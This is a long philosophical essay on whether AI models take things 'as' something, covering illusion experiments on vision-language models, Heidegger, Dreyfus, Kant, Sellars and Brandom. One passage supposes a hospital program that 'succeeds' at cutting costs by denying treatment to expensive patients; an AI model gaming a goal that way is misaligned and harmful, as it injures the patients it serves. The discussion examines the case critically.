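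His evidence from inside the model is more interesting. He identified features in its vision component that respond to pictures of either ducks or rabbits. Both sets were active for all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit, although about 92% of the captions mentioned only a duck. Across all the kinds of figure, the features for both readings were active for 50 of 69 images. That total is weaker evidence than it seems, because a set counted as active if it exceeded its median level on plain pictures of the *other* reading. By that test, about half of all plain ducks would also count as activating the rabbit features. The result for the 12 duck-rabbits is much harder to attribute to chance. When Agate strengthened the rabbit features, a third of the captions switched to a rabbit, but the same method never produced a reading of the figure that can be a young or an old woman.

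These are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about what the strongest systems of 2026 can do. Agate mentions a larger benchmark, AmbiBench, which has 2,238 ambiguous images. Another small model, InternVL3-2B, scored 29% on it, and 42% when researchers amplified the parts of the model involved in switching between readings. None of this work has reproduced the way the figure alternates for a person who keeps looking at it. Takatsuki and colleagues point out that a model that answers differently when asked again has not necessarily switched as people do, and that similar reports are not evidence of similar experience.

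### Illusions in a current model

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He left out ambiguous figures because they have no single correct answer, but his results bear on the difference between how a thing looks and what one believes about it. He drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, reversing the elements that cause the illusion in some and removing them in others. He asked about each image in eight ways, including a neutral question, one that first stated a falsehood and one that first stated the truth. In total, he collected 460,800 answers.

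When asked which line was *actually* longer, the models gave the illusory answer 0.4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and whether it could reason before answering. When told that the lines were equal and asked which *looked* longer, they gave it 71% to 89% of the time. That wording encourages the model to pick a side, so Watanabe also checked whether the choice depended on the drawing. When Sonnet with reasoning picked a side, it chose the one that looks longer, larger or lighter to people 85% of the time, even though the illusion had switched sides in half of the images. Haiku without reasoning picked sides almost at random.

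Sonnet's answers fit the pattern of the straight stick that still looks bent in water, but they may have a different cause. The model could have learned how people describe such figures and applied this to new drawings, and Watanabe says his data cannot rule this out. There is also direct evidence that models can recognize a figure without seeing the illusion. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs suggest a white triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outward, the triangle should have disappeared, but the models still reported it in 90–100% of their answers. The problem Ullman found in 2024 therefore remains, though now only for some figures.

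### Krämer on meaning-blind chatbots

Krämer (2025), in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, argues that chatbots are meaning-blind, in a stronger sense than Wittgenstein's: they process language without interpreting it at all. We can divide a written text into words and sentences, which have meanings, or into tokens, the short strings of characters that a language model works with, which need not have any. In German, *Bank* can mean a bench or a financial institution. A model tells the two apart by nearby words such as "pond" or "credit", and Krämer holds that its calculations of distance between points take the place of meaning. She does not consider meaning-blindness a defect. People have long done written arithmetic by following rules for digits without thinking about the numbers, and she thinks machines are useful to us because they work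 so differently from us.

Krämer compares these two ways of handling a text to the duck and the rabbit, because the text stays the same while people interpret it and machines compute with it. She admits the analogy has limits, and they are serious. The drawing depicts both a duck and a rabbit, and a single viewer can see first one and then the other. Handling a text as tokens is more like handling the drawing as marks of ink.

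The experiments with images bear on one of Krämer's premises, that chatbots remain confined to a world of text. She sets images aside, but vision-language models do get something from outside text, and in Takatsuki and colleagues' main model the answer depended on particular parts of a drawing. Krämer could still describe this as more calculation without interpretation, and no test score would prove her wrong unless she named something that interpretation makes possible and calculation does not. Her example of an airport display suggests where to look, since passengers interpret the data as actual arrivals and act accordingly, for instance by going to meet a flight.

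Meaning-blindness in Wittgenstein's sense is even harder to test. A meaning-blind person would use *Bank* correctly in every sentence, so a model that does the same might still be meaning-blind. We could ask the model to say "till" and mean it as a verb, but it would probably reply that it had done so, because that is what people say.

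## Heidegger on using things and describing them as something

Martin Heidegger, who had been Husserl's assistant, argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that we first understand things by using them, and that looking at them and describing them come later. He would have said that a diner takes her fork for a fork by eating with it, whereas Wittgenstein thought it made no sense to say that she takes it for a fork.

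### Understanding by using

A carpenter who picks up a hammer does not usually think about it. Heidegger calls things we use in this way "ready-to-hand", and things that are merely there to be looked at "present-at-hand". The hammer is for driving nails and the nails are for fastening boards, and none of them would be what it is without the others, so we have to understand the whole arrangement, at least roughly, before we can understand any item in it. Heidegger says we encounter even a room as a place to live in before we notice the separate things it contains.

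In section 32, Heidegger uses "interpretation" for the step that makes such understanding explicit. When the carpenter repairs or prepares something, she singles out what it is for and then understands it *as* something. She need not say anything to do this, just as we see a thing as a table or a bridge without making a statement about it.

Heidegger holds that we perceive things as something from the start, rather than perceiving bare objects and then attaching meanings to them. Seeing a thing without any "as" takes effort, and someone who merely stares at a tool has momentarily stopped understanding it. This goes further than Gurwitsch's objection to Husserl, because the carpenter's work organises her perception. But Heidegger's claim is about what she understands first, and light still has to reach her eyes before she sees a hammer. So starting from pixel values doesn't show that a robot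 lacks Heidegger's "as".

### What an interpreter brings along

Heidegger holds that every interpretation depends on a "fore-structure" with three parts. Suppose a woman in a kitchen wants a jar from a high shelf and looks at a chair.

Her *fore-having* is what she already understands about kitchens, shelves, furniture, climbing and falling before she looks at this particular chair. Her *fore-sight* is the respect in which she considers the chair. She wants to know whether it will hold her, so she considers its firmness rather than its colour. Heidegger says that fore-sight "takes the first cut" out of what we have in advance. Her *fore-conception* is the set of concepts she is ready to apply to the chair, here the concept of a step. Heidegger adds that such concepts can come from the thing itself or be forced on it.

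This looks like a circle, since she can interpret the chair only if she already understands it. Heidegger accepts the circle and thinks we should enter it in the right way, by working out our preconceptions from the things themselves instead of taking them from popular opinion. If the seat wobbles, she should give up the idea that the chair can serve as a step.

In Akbulut and colleagues' robot with the crates, the trained model roughly corresponds to fore-having, the choice of relevant features to fore-sight, and the range of acceptable values to fore-conception. The robot can revise its choice of features after a failed attempt, but it cannot revise the task, which people gave it.

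### From "Too heavy!" to the property of heaviness

In Section 33, Heidegger uses the example of a hammer to trace the shift from using a thing to theorizing about it. While the work goes well, the carpenter understands the hammer by swinging it, and her attention is on the boards. Then her arm tires and she puts the hammer aside for a lighter one, perhaps saying "Too heavy!" For Heidegger, putting it aside is already an interpretation, because she takes the hammer as too heavy for this job. She no longer uses the hammer without noticing it, but what she notices about it still concerns the work.

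A carpenter might say, "The hammer is too heavy." Heidegger thinks that such an assertion points out the hammer itself, gives it a definite character and lets other people share in seeing it that way. Her apprentice can repeat the sentence to someone who has never seen the hammer. But the sentence narrows attention to the hammer and its weight, and away from the rest of the workshop. People who pass it on may also lose sight of what she noticed.

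A logician may restate the sentence as "The hammer has the property of heaviness." This drops the word "too", and with it any reference to the job the hammer is needed for. Heidegger points out later in the book that even "the hammer is heavy" can be meant in two ways. It can mean that the hammer is hard to handle, or that it has a weight, presses on what lies under it and falls if nothing supports it. In the second sense, the hammer is as heavy for a blacksmith as for a child. That sense is useful in physics, but not for deciding who should use which hammer.

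Heidegger calls the "as" of use the hermeneutic "as", and the "as" of statements that assign a property the apophantic "as". He thinks the second derives from the first when a statement cuts the thing off from the network of uses. He also mentions many intermediate cases, such as reports, descriptions and stories. Most of the text that language models learn from falls among these intermediate cases. The models have therefore encountered more than the apophantic "as", but they have encountered the hermeneutic "as" only in the words of people who were using things.

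### Why somebody's existence has to be at issue

Heidegger traces the purposes a hammer serves. The hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, and fastening is for protection against bad weather. That protection is for the sake of sheltering Dasein, his term for the kind of being that we are. The chain ends there because living in a house is not equipment for something else.

Heidegger says that Dasein differs from other entities because its own being is an issue for it. A carpenter makes herself a good or a bad carpenter by what she does, and this matters to her. Nothing is at stake for a hammer, even if it breaks. This gives him a reason to connect the "as" with Dasein, since a hammer can be too heavy only for a job, a job has a purpose, and the purpose has to matter to someone. He concludes that only Dasein can be meaningful or meaningless. He calls everything else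 "unmeaning", but doesn't intend this as a value judgement.

The chain shows at most that purposes end in someone's concerns, not that this person must be the one using the tool. A hired carpenter builds a house for other people, but she has a life of her own in which the job matters. A robot that climbs on a chair to fetch its owner's jar may have no such life. We could still say that it uses the chair as a step for the owner's purposes, but then the owner would provide the standard by which the chair is good or bad. To deny the robot the hermeneutic "as" altogether, Heidegger needs the further premise that whoever uses a thing as something must have purposes of its own.

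### The stone, the lizard and the bee

Heidegger applied this to animals in his lectures of 1929–30. He held that the stone is worldless, the animal is "poor in world" and man is world-forming. A stone lies on the path but has no access to it. A lizard seeks out a warm rock and looks for it again if moved away. The rock is therefore given to the lizard in some way, but not *as* a rock. Heidegger suggests crossing out the word "rock" when we say what the lizard is lying on.

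*Heidegger's Animals* (2012) stresses that this poverty is relative to humans, and that Heidegger acknowledged the falcon's eyesight and the dog's sense of smell. He said that the animal both has and does not have a world, but he did not qualify his denial that animals can take something as something.

His best-known evidence is an experiment with bees. A bee given more honey than it can drink eventually stops and flies off, as though it had recognised that there was too much. But if an experimenter cuts away its abdomen while it is drinking, the bee keeps drinking and the honey runs out behind it. Heidegger infers that the bee never recognised the honey as present. Feeling full normally stops the drinking, and a bee without an abdomen never feels full. He calls this condition "captivation", meaning that the bee's drives absorb it so completely that it cannot take up a position towards the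 honey.

The experiment shows what makes a bee stop drinking, but reveals little about what the bee takes the honey as. People also depend on signals they don't choose. In 1998, Rozin and colleagues offered two patients with severe amnesia a second lunch shortly after their first, and both ate it. Nobody would conclude from this that they did not take the food as food.

Later research on bees also makes captivation look less complete. Heidegger described a bee that spent hours in a dark box and then flew off at its old angle to the sun, as if the sun had not moved. Karl von Frisch and others later showed that honeybees can allow for the sun's movement. In a 2017 experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target to get sugar water. The demonstrator always used the farthest of three balls, because the other two were fixed in place. When the observers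 were given three movable balls, they generally used the nearest, even if it was a different colour. They had learned something about what the ball was for rather than just copying a movement.

Wild capuchin monkeys come closer to what Heidegger's carpenter does when he lays aside an unsuitable hammer. They crack nuts with stones, and Visalberghi and colleagues found in 2009 that the monkeys choose stones heavy enough for the job. When the experimenters made size a misleading clue to weight, the monkeys moved, lifted or tapped the stones before choosing. Heidegger said that laying aside the hammer is an interpretation even when nobody speaks, so it is hard to see why rejecting an unsuitable stone should not be one.

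Jacques Derrida's *The Animal That Therefore I Am (More to Follow)* (2002) is part of a 1997 address whose later parts dealt with Heidegger, among others. According to *Political Animals*, Derrida insisted that there is no such thing as "the animal" in general. A thesis about "the animal" groups the bee with the chimpanzee and separates both from us. Derrida also asked whether human beings ever have access to things as they are in themselves, apart from human needs and projects. If they do not, Heidegger may have denied animals something that people lack too.

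Alasdair MacIntyre made a more empirical complaint in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), arguing that Heidegger generalised about animals from creatures such as bees and lizards and neglected dogs, apes and dolphins. MacIntyre describes a young cat that eats a shrew as it would a mouse, becomes ill and leaves shrews alone from then on. The cat had treated the shrew as a mouse and then corrected itself without language.

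Heidegger's own examples also fit badly with *Being and Time*. He says the rock is not given to the lizard as a rock in such a way that the lizard could ask about its minerals. But asking about minerals belongs to the apophantic "as", which he considered secondary. He also says that a blade of grass is just a "beetle-path" for the beetle climbing it, and a path is something one uses. The best defence of his position is that the beetle cannot separate the thing from its use, whereas a carpenter can regard one object as a poor hammer and a good paperweight. That is a difference in flexibility, which animals or machines could have to different degrees.

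### Dreyfus on relevance and background

Hubert Dreyfus, who compared Husserl with Minsky's frames, also used Heidegger to criticize the artificial intelligence of his day. His target in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. One of his examples is betting on a horse. A program can store the horse's age, its past results and its jockey's record. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and such facts sometimes decide the race.

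No list of relevant facts is complete, because almost any fact can become relevant. Storing more facts makes it harder for a program to find the few that matter now. We could give it rules for finding them, but these rules apply only in some situations, so the program would need further rules to recognise the situation, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they already see what matters in a situation. He thought they rely on a background of skills and habits, such as knowing how far to stand from someone in conversation, and denied that this background consists of beliefs anyone could write down.

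The regress is a strong argument against building common sense entirely out of explicit rules, but it is weaker against systems that select what is relevant without consulting a rule. Dreyfus recognised this about neural networks, though he argued that a network would generalise as we do only if it shared our needs, desires and kind of body.

Some researchers tried to follow Heidegger. Rodney Brooks built robots that responded directly to their surroundings without an internal model of the world. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a game-playing program that represented things by their role in the player's activity, such as "the block I'm pushing". That sounds much like a hermeneutic "as". But in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007), Dreyfus objected that Brooks's robots reacted only to fixed features and did not learn, and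 that Pengi's programmers had chosen the roles in advance. He preferred Walter Freeman's theory of the brain, in which an animal's experience changes how its whole brain responds to what is significant for it. He thought that even a model built on that theory would have to include our particular needs and bodies before things could matter to it as they do to us.

### Okrent: a computer might think without thinking being a program

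In 1996, Mark Okrent drew a different conclusion from the same philosophy. He distinguished the question of what it is to think from the question of which things think, and argued that Heidegger answered only the first.

On Okrent's reading, nothing can have thoughts unless it acts for ends and uses tools as people ought to use them. A hammer may work well as a paperweight, but that is not how one should use a hammer, and a broken hammer is still a hammer. A community's practices set these norms, not an individual's wishes. A program specifies what a system will do when it receives a certain input. Since no description of what a system will do states what it should do, having a mind cannot consist in running a program.

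This resembles Searle's argument that rules for symbols are not enough for meaning. But Searle thinks the missing element is consciousness, whereas Okrent's Heidegger thinks it is purposeful action under social norms. A computer running a program might also act in this way, since "following these formal rules" and "acting as one should" are different descriptions that could both be true of one machine. Okrent adds that copying a person's movements would not guarantee success, because the same movements in a different social setting might not count as using a tool properly. To find out whether a computer can act in this way, we would have to try to build one that does.

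Okrent is right that Dreyfus needs more than the failure of definitions by program to rule out thinking computers. But Okrent deliberately analyses what Heidegger calls care, the structure of a being concerned about its own existence, only as far as purposeful activity in a world. If care requires more than that, a computer could meet all of Okrent's conditions and still not meet Heidegger's. Okrent's conditions are also demanding, because a user has to act as it should *because* it should. A robot that puts down a hammer after a scolding might have learned the norm, or might only have learned to avoid scoldings.

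### Heideggerian diagnoses of language models

Language models have revived these arguments because they handle context without hand-written rules of relevance. Zhang (2024), in *Should We Fear Large Language Models?*, compares the relations between words in such models with both of Heidegger's ways of encountering things. A text may connect "hammer" with driving nails or with weight. The comparison suggests what a model can learn from our descriptions of use, but it doesn't show that the model uses anything. Some writers go further and claim that a model's word vectors realise Heidegger's "as".

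Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that language models produce fluent but false text because their words relate only to other words, whereas human understanding is grounded in time, mood and care. For example, if a question assumes that Aristotle learned from Galileo, a model may explain how he did, even though it gives the right dates when asked directly.

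That is the kind of relevance failure Dreyfus described, because the model has the fact but does not use it. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but argue that further training and access to outside sources only hide the underlying defect, which will reappear elsewhere. This makes their account difficult to test, since they can count errors as evidence for it and dismiss improvements as hiding the defect. They also claim that a model can never hold back because it has to produce another word. But the next words can be "I don't know", so having to continue does not force it to make up an answer.

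Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives Dreyfus's opponents more credit, granting that "attention" escapes the regress of rules. Roughly, for each piece of text, the model scores how relevant the other pieces are, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to combine information from the pieces. It does this many times in parallel, using learned criteria, and Shakeri likens each criterion to an "as"-structure of its own. But he thinks the model only calculates relevance and does not care about it, because it has no death to face and nothing at stake.

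One of Shakeri's examples is image generators that draw trousers with three legs. He says they make this mistake because they have no grasp of trousers as something for a two-legged body to wear. The research he cites gives a more specific cause. These generators fit small patches together and can keep each patch consistent with its neighbours while getting the whole wrong. That explains the third leg without reference to care. Shakeri says he means to add to such explanations, not replace them, and that his parallels are interpretive. If so, they cannot support his much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is a "category error".

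*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) describes a related criticism, inspired by Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer, that language models lack a world, a tradition and the understanding that people reach in dialogue. A model's training text contains a great deal of tradition, so the objection must be that the model does not belong to the tradition it reproduces.

### What survives of Dreyfus's case

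Dreyfus's argument against explicit rules has held up well. The systems that now handle context learned to do so from examples, not from a list of everything that might matter to a horse race. His wider expectation, that a machine without our body and needs could not reliably pick out what is relevant to us, has held up less well, because he underestimated how much a machine could learn about human relevance from what people have written. A Heideggerian can answer that this relevance is borrowed, since people to whom things mattered had to write the text first, but the origin of the machine's ability does not settle what the machine can now do with it.

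Systems that act through tools weaken another part of the case. Suppose a language model that operates a computer tries a search command, finds it too slow for a large folder, and switches to another. It has set aside a tool that didn't suit the job, without needing to state that the command was slow. If it also works out what the results are for and stops when it has what it needs, it uses the command within a network of purposes. This is a good candidate for the hermeneutic "as", in the sense of *treating* something as something. The evidence would be weaker if the model switched commands only in situations almost identical to its training examples, because its training would then have settled in advance what each command was for, much as Pengi's programmers settled the roles in their game.

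None of this affects the demand that things matter to the machine. John Haugeland, a student of Dreyfus, expressed that demand by saying that computers don't give a damn. While machines kept missing what was relevant, their lack of care seemed to explain why. As they improve, there are fewer failures for it to explain, and the demand has to rest on Heidegger's argument about where purposes end. Shakeri still expects a practical difference, because he thinks a system without care cannot question the goal it has been given. In his example, a hospital program meant to reduce costs "succeeds" by denying treatment to expensive patients. A language model in the same position might well object to the goal. Shakeri could say that it was only trained to object, but people also learn from others when to object, so he would have to explain how people's objections are different.

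## The difference between sorting things and applying a concept to them

Someone who objects to a goal judges that it is wrong, and she can usually say why. Immanuel Kant held in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that judging something means bringing it under a concept. A person who judges that the animal at the gate is a dog brings it under the concept "dog".

### Kant on judging

Kant thought of concepts as rules. Houlgate (2013), in *Hegel and Brandom on Norms, Concepts and Logical Categories*, explains that for Kant the concept "dog" is a rule for what counts as a dog, not a picture in the mind. A picture of one dog could not serve as this rule, because it doesn't settle which other animals are similar enough to count as dogs.

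A rule needs something to apply to. When a dog walks past a gap in a fence, a viewer sees its head, then its flank, then its tail. To see one dog, she has to take in each part, keep the earlier parts in mind and recognise that they belong together. Kant calls this uniting "synthesis". He adds that the perceptions must all belong to a single thinker, who could say "I think" of each of them. If one person saw only the head and another only the tail, neither would have seen the whole dog.

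Kant also separates judgement from association. A woman who notices that she feels pressure whenever she carries a certain stone has associated two of her experiences. If she judges that the stone *is* heavy, she makes a claim about the stone, which other people can dispute. A system that records which things usually occur together has not yet made such a claim.

Kant pointed out that if applying a rule always required another rule, no one could ever begin. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. Dreyfus's regress of rules has the same form.

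### Iron, parrots and people

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and his successor Robert Brandom developed Kant's idea into an account of what people do with words. They begin with things that sort without applying concepts. Iron, for example, rusts in wet surroundings but not in dry ones, and so sorts its surroundings into two kinds. Brandom (2007), in *The structure of desire and recognition*, points out that every physical object reliably responds to some things in one way and to others in another. If responding in this way were enough for awareness, every physical object would be aware.

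A trainer could teach a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A person might make the same sounds, but she can also conclude that the object is coloured, deny that it is green, and give a reason for her claim, for example that she is looking at it in daylight. For Sellars, to credit someone with knowledge is to place her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. It follows that no one can have the concept "red" without having many others.

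Sellars described moves from perceiving to saying, from one statement to another, and from saying to doing. *A Thought Disincarnate* accordingly presents sapience, the capacity for thought, as perception, inference and action bound together. An image classifier that outputs "red" is like a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red, because it responds to the color but can't infer anything from the word. A language model trained only on text can write what follows from "this is red" but has never responded to anything red. A model that controls a robot with a camera makes all three kinds of move, at least outwardly.

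Neither philosopher says how many inferences a speaker has to master. A small child who says "red" knows few of them and learns the rest gradually, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp line between the parrot and the person.

### The hungry animal and the robot's charger

Brandom places hungry animals between rusting iron and people, who apply concepts. He distinguishes an animal's desire (hunger), its activity (eating) and the significance objects can have for it (food). The animal treats something as food by eating it, but only things that relieve its hunger really are food. Unlike rusting iron, the animal can therefore be wrong, and a disappointment may change what it eats in future.

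Desire also helps determine which object the animal is dealing with. Brandom borrows an example from Daniel Dennett, in which a rat learns to press a bar when a note sounds. During training, walking to the bar always meant taking three steps forward. If we then put the rat six steps away, we expect it to walk all the way to the bar. Brandom likewise expects a bird to return to its nest after someone has moved the nest a little along the branch.

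A robot vacuum cleaner that looks for its charger has a counterpart to each part of this structure. Its low battery corresponds to hunger, docking to eating, and the charger to food. If it docks with an unplugged charger, it has treated a useless object as a source of power. Whether it resembles the rat depends on its design. If someone moves the charger, a robot that follows its signal will find it, but a robot that drives to stored coordinates will stop on empty floor. A robot that returns to the unplugged charger all night also lacks the rat's ability to learn from disappointment.

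The comparison exposes a weakness in Brandom's standard. If food is whatever relieves hunger, an animal that relieves its hunger by filling its stomach with something indigestible has eaten food. Similarly, a robot with a faulty sensor might register a full battery at a dead charger. To call either mistaken, we have to ask what the hunger or the reading is *for*. Brandom does explain desires by what they contribute to an animal's life, such as nutrition and reproduction. A robot's makers chose its purposes, and it is a further question whether training could give it a standard of its own.

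Brandom calls the animal's condition "proto-consciousness". The animal treats something as food without judging that it is food, since a mistake leads to disappointment rather than a conflict between claims.

### Keeping score in a conversation

For Brandom, a speaker who makes a claim undertakes a commitment, as she would by making a promise. She commits herself to whatever follows from the claim, and others can ask whether she is entitled to it, meaning whether she has sufficient justification. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes how speakers attribute commitments and entitlements to one another, which Brandom calls "scorekeeping". Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Understanding a claim means knowing how it changes the commitments and entitlements that speakers attribute to one another.

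Suppose a woman tells a language model that she has a sturdy wooden chair, and asks whether she can use it as a step.

| Move | What she can hold the model to | Its entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers that the chair will bear her weight. | The chair will bear her weight. | Her description supports the claim. |
| She asks what follows. It says that she can stand on the seat, but that she may still not reach the shelf. | She can stand on the seat. It has made no claim that she will reach the shelf. | The same description supports this. |
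| She objects that one leg is cracked. It withdraws its claim and tells her to use something else. | The chair may give way. | The crack supports the new claim and removes the support for the old one. |

A competent speaker could have given all three answers. To test how much the withdrawal shows, we should try a different challenge. If the woman had written only "I doubt it", without mentioning a crack, the model would have had no new reason to withdraw its claim. A model that withdrew it just as quickly would be responding to disagreement instead of to reasons. A good scorekeeper also keeps track of what the other speaker has said. If the woman had said earlier that the chair was on castors and now said that it couldn't roll, the model's reply should include a question about the inconsistency.

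Even a correct answer may not result from an inference. The talk *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* contrasts two ways of studying this. Researchers who ask whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to the computation behind its answer have mostly looked at patterns of input and output. Philosophers have usually said that to infer is to construe the evidence in a certain way and draw a conclusion *because* of that construal, which is a form of taking-as. In the example, the model would have to take the crack as a weakness in the chair and withdraw its claim for that reason.

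We could replace the crack with one in the varnish and see whether the model still withdraws. If it doesn't, its answer depends on whether the crack weakens the chair. Someone who thinks construing is more than this pattern of dependence would need to say what else to look for.

### Brandom's test for artificial intelligence

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom asked whether we can break concept use down into simpler abilities that are not themselves concept use and combine them by an algorithm. For example, someone who can multiply and subtract can do long division by performing these operations in the right order. If concept use can be broken down in the same way, a machine with the simpler abilities could come to use concepts.

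*A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) applies Brandom's levels to machines that learn from rewards. Simple performers are at the bottom and only react. Rational beings come next and give and ask for reasons, followed by logical beings, who can also make explicit what follows from what, as we do with the word "if".

Brandom doubted that the simple abilities would be enough, mainly because of how people update their beliefs. As in Dreyfus's horse race, any fact might matter, and a thinker has to ignore most of them. Jerry Fodor had illustrated this by calling a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching on the refrigerator turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, a change that people sensibly ignore. Brandom argued that only language users can consider such properties, so the skill of ignoring them cannot be built from abilities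 that creatures without language have.

Language models challenge this argument, as they did Dreyfus's. A model consists of operations such as adding and multiplying numbers, none of which is concept use. If a model can revise its claims sensibly without being distracted by fridgeons, then simple operations are enough for updating. It learned to do so from texts by concept users, but Brandom's test concerns what an ability consists of, not where it came from. He also recognised training as a different way to gain new abilities, the way children learn to speak. A language model involves both, because training produces an algorithm that can then run without further training.

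The test shows that if a model uses concepts, concept use can be broken down. It cannot establish whether a model does, so a critic can accept the result and still deny that any model uses concepts.

### Sapience without sentience

Brandom and others distinguish sapience from sentience, the capacity to perceive and feel. The philosopher Ryan Simonelli, who gave several talks in 2025 entitled "Sapience without Sentience", argues that having a concept means mastering the inferential role of an expression. Texts are full of examples of the inferences people make, so a model trained on text could in principle acquire that mastery, whether or not it feels anything.

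The argument depends on which rules belong to a word's meaning. *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli, 2023) distinguishes two answers. A "strong" inferentialist, as most readers take Brandom to be, includes rules that connect perceptual states to sentences, and sentences to intentional actions. A "hyper-inferentialist" includes only rules that connect sentences to other sentences. A text-only model might have everything it needs to grasp "red" on the hyper-inferentialist view, but it would be missing part of the concept on the strong view.

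Colour words are a hard case for hyper-inferentialism. "Red" and "green" each imply "coloured" and exclude the other, so these inferences don't distinguish them. Sentences about blood, grass and traffic lights help to, and English probably contains enough of them to distinguish the two words completely. But a person who has never seen red seems to lack something when she uses the word, and a hyper-inferentialist has to say that this is not part of its meaning.

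Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that inferentialism suits the Transformer architecture behind most language models, partly because the theory does not start from the idea that words stand for things. They also think the fit is limited, because Brandom's theory deals with whole propositions and the models compute below that level. This limits how well the theory can describe the machinery, but it is hardly evidence against understanding, because nerve cells don't deal with whole propositions either.

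In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue instead that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. An inferentialist is likely to reject the first premise, because she explains intentions by their place in the practice of giving reasons, rather than the reverse.

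### Who answers for a model's claims

Other inferentialists think that mastering inferences is not enough, because someone who makes a claim also takes responsibility for it. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that sophisticated behaviour alone does not enable a model to take part in giving and asking for reasons, since models lack the necessary normative status. It proposes classifying communication through such systems as "degenerate speech acts". According to *Asymmetric Communication*, models cause people to keep score, but the models do not keep score themselves.

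A 2024 legal case illustrates the objection. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, as it would have for an error elsewhere on the airline's website.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton considers a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris". The sentence supports some inferences and rules out others, and the model can revise it when challenged. If having this role makes a sentence an assertion, the model has made one. The claim that models keep no score also needs qualifying. A model that noticed the contradiction about the castors would be tracking the woman's commitments, which is at least part of keeping score.

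People hold models to account in a limited way when they ask for reasons, point out contradictions and stop relying on a model that is often wrong. Parents treat a small child's words as claims before she can answer for them, and this helps her become a responsible speaker. But Brandom requires recognition to be mutual, and few people think they owe a chatbot an answer when it challenges them. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it."* takes its title from a position in between, offered by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale.

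Brandom's essay also suggests what would make a commitment a model's own. He says people identify with a commitment by being willing to risk or sacrifice something for it. His extreme example is the samurai, whose code may require his death. Resigning over a principle also counts, and so does giving up one belief because it conflicts with another. A model can do something like the last of these when it has said both that a chair is safe and that its leg is cracked, and withdraws one claim because of the conflict.

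The sacrifice may not last, however, because the same model may repeat the withdrawn claim in the next conversation. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau points out that models may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions. He draws on Brandom to move the debate from reference to commitment and accountability. If a claim changes from one conversation to the next, it is hard to say whether the commitment belonged to the trained network or only to the conversation. A system that remembered its corrections and applied them later would avoid much of this problem.

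### Fazi and Denson on synthesis

The question of what holds a model's claims together is close to Kant's question about the "I think". M. Beatrice Fazi and Shane Denson, who both write on the philosophy of digital media, debated it in 2025. Fazi had argued in 2024 that language models perform synthesis, meaning that they combine many representations into a structured whole. She calls the text they produce "synthetic" for this reason, not because it is fake. She argues that since a model has no direct access to the external world, it builds its own world from the relations among its representations.

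Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, accepts that models synthesise real language but denies that they have a world separate from ours. Following Donald Davidson, he argues that we can recognise a model's mistakes only by assuming that its words are about the same world as our words. The people who wrote the model's training text lived in that world, and their beliefs shape its output as a whole, even though those beliefs don't correspond to particular sentences.

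Denson also thinks that synthesis does not require Kant's "I think". Husserl described how, when someone walks around a tree, its successive views combine before she reflects on herself. Denson considers this a better model for a network without a self. He still does not consider machines equal to people, and suggests that Heidegger's phrase "poor in world", which is unfair to animals, might suit machines.

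Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that Kant's subject is a formal condition for uniting representations, not a particular person, so in a language model the unity can belong to a structure rather than a self. She also rejects Denson's point about mistakes. She thinks a hallucination is an error only for the people who read it, and that for the model the output is true insofar as it coheres with the model's own representations. She leaves open whether models understand anything.

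Fazi is right that Kant's "I think" need not refer to a human being. But judgement differs from association because someone who judges that a stone is heavy can be wrong about the stone, and her reply about hallucinations abandons this difference. If coherence were the only standard, a model could never be wrong about a stone, however well it united its representations.

Models can also be incoherent. A model may say that Aristotle learned from Galileo but, when asked, give dates that make this impossible. Brandom interprets Kant's unity of the thinker as the task of drawing the consequences of one's commitments and giving up those that conflict. On this interpretation, connections between a network's parts do not give it the unity that judgement needs. The network would have to notice that the dates rule out the claim about Galileo and stop making that claim.

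## What fixes the aspect, and when a system counts as wrong

A model that outputs "Aristotle learned from Galileo" is wrong about Aristotle only if something in the model is about Aristotle. Since the late 1970s, many philosophers have tried to explain what an inner state is about without relying on anyone's interpretation of it. Most start from causes. On their account, a certain state in a person's brain is about dogs because dogs cause it.

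But other things cause the state too, such as a fox in poor light, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. We want to say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But we could also say that her state represents *dog or fox*, in which case she has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. A theory that can't solve it can't account for error or for what she takes the animal as.

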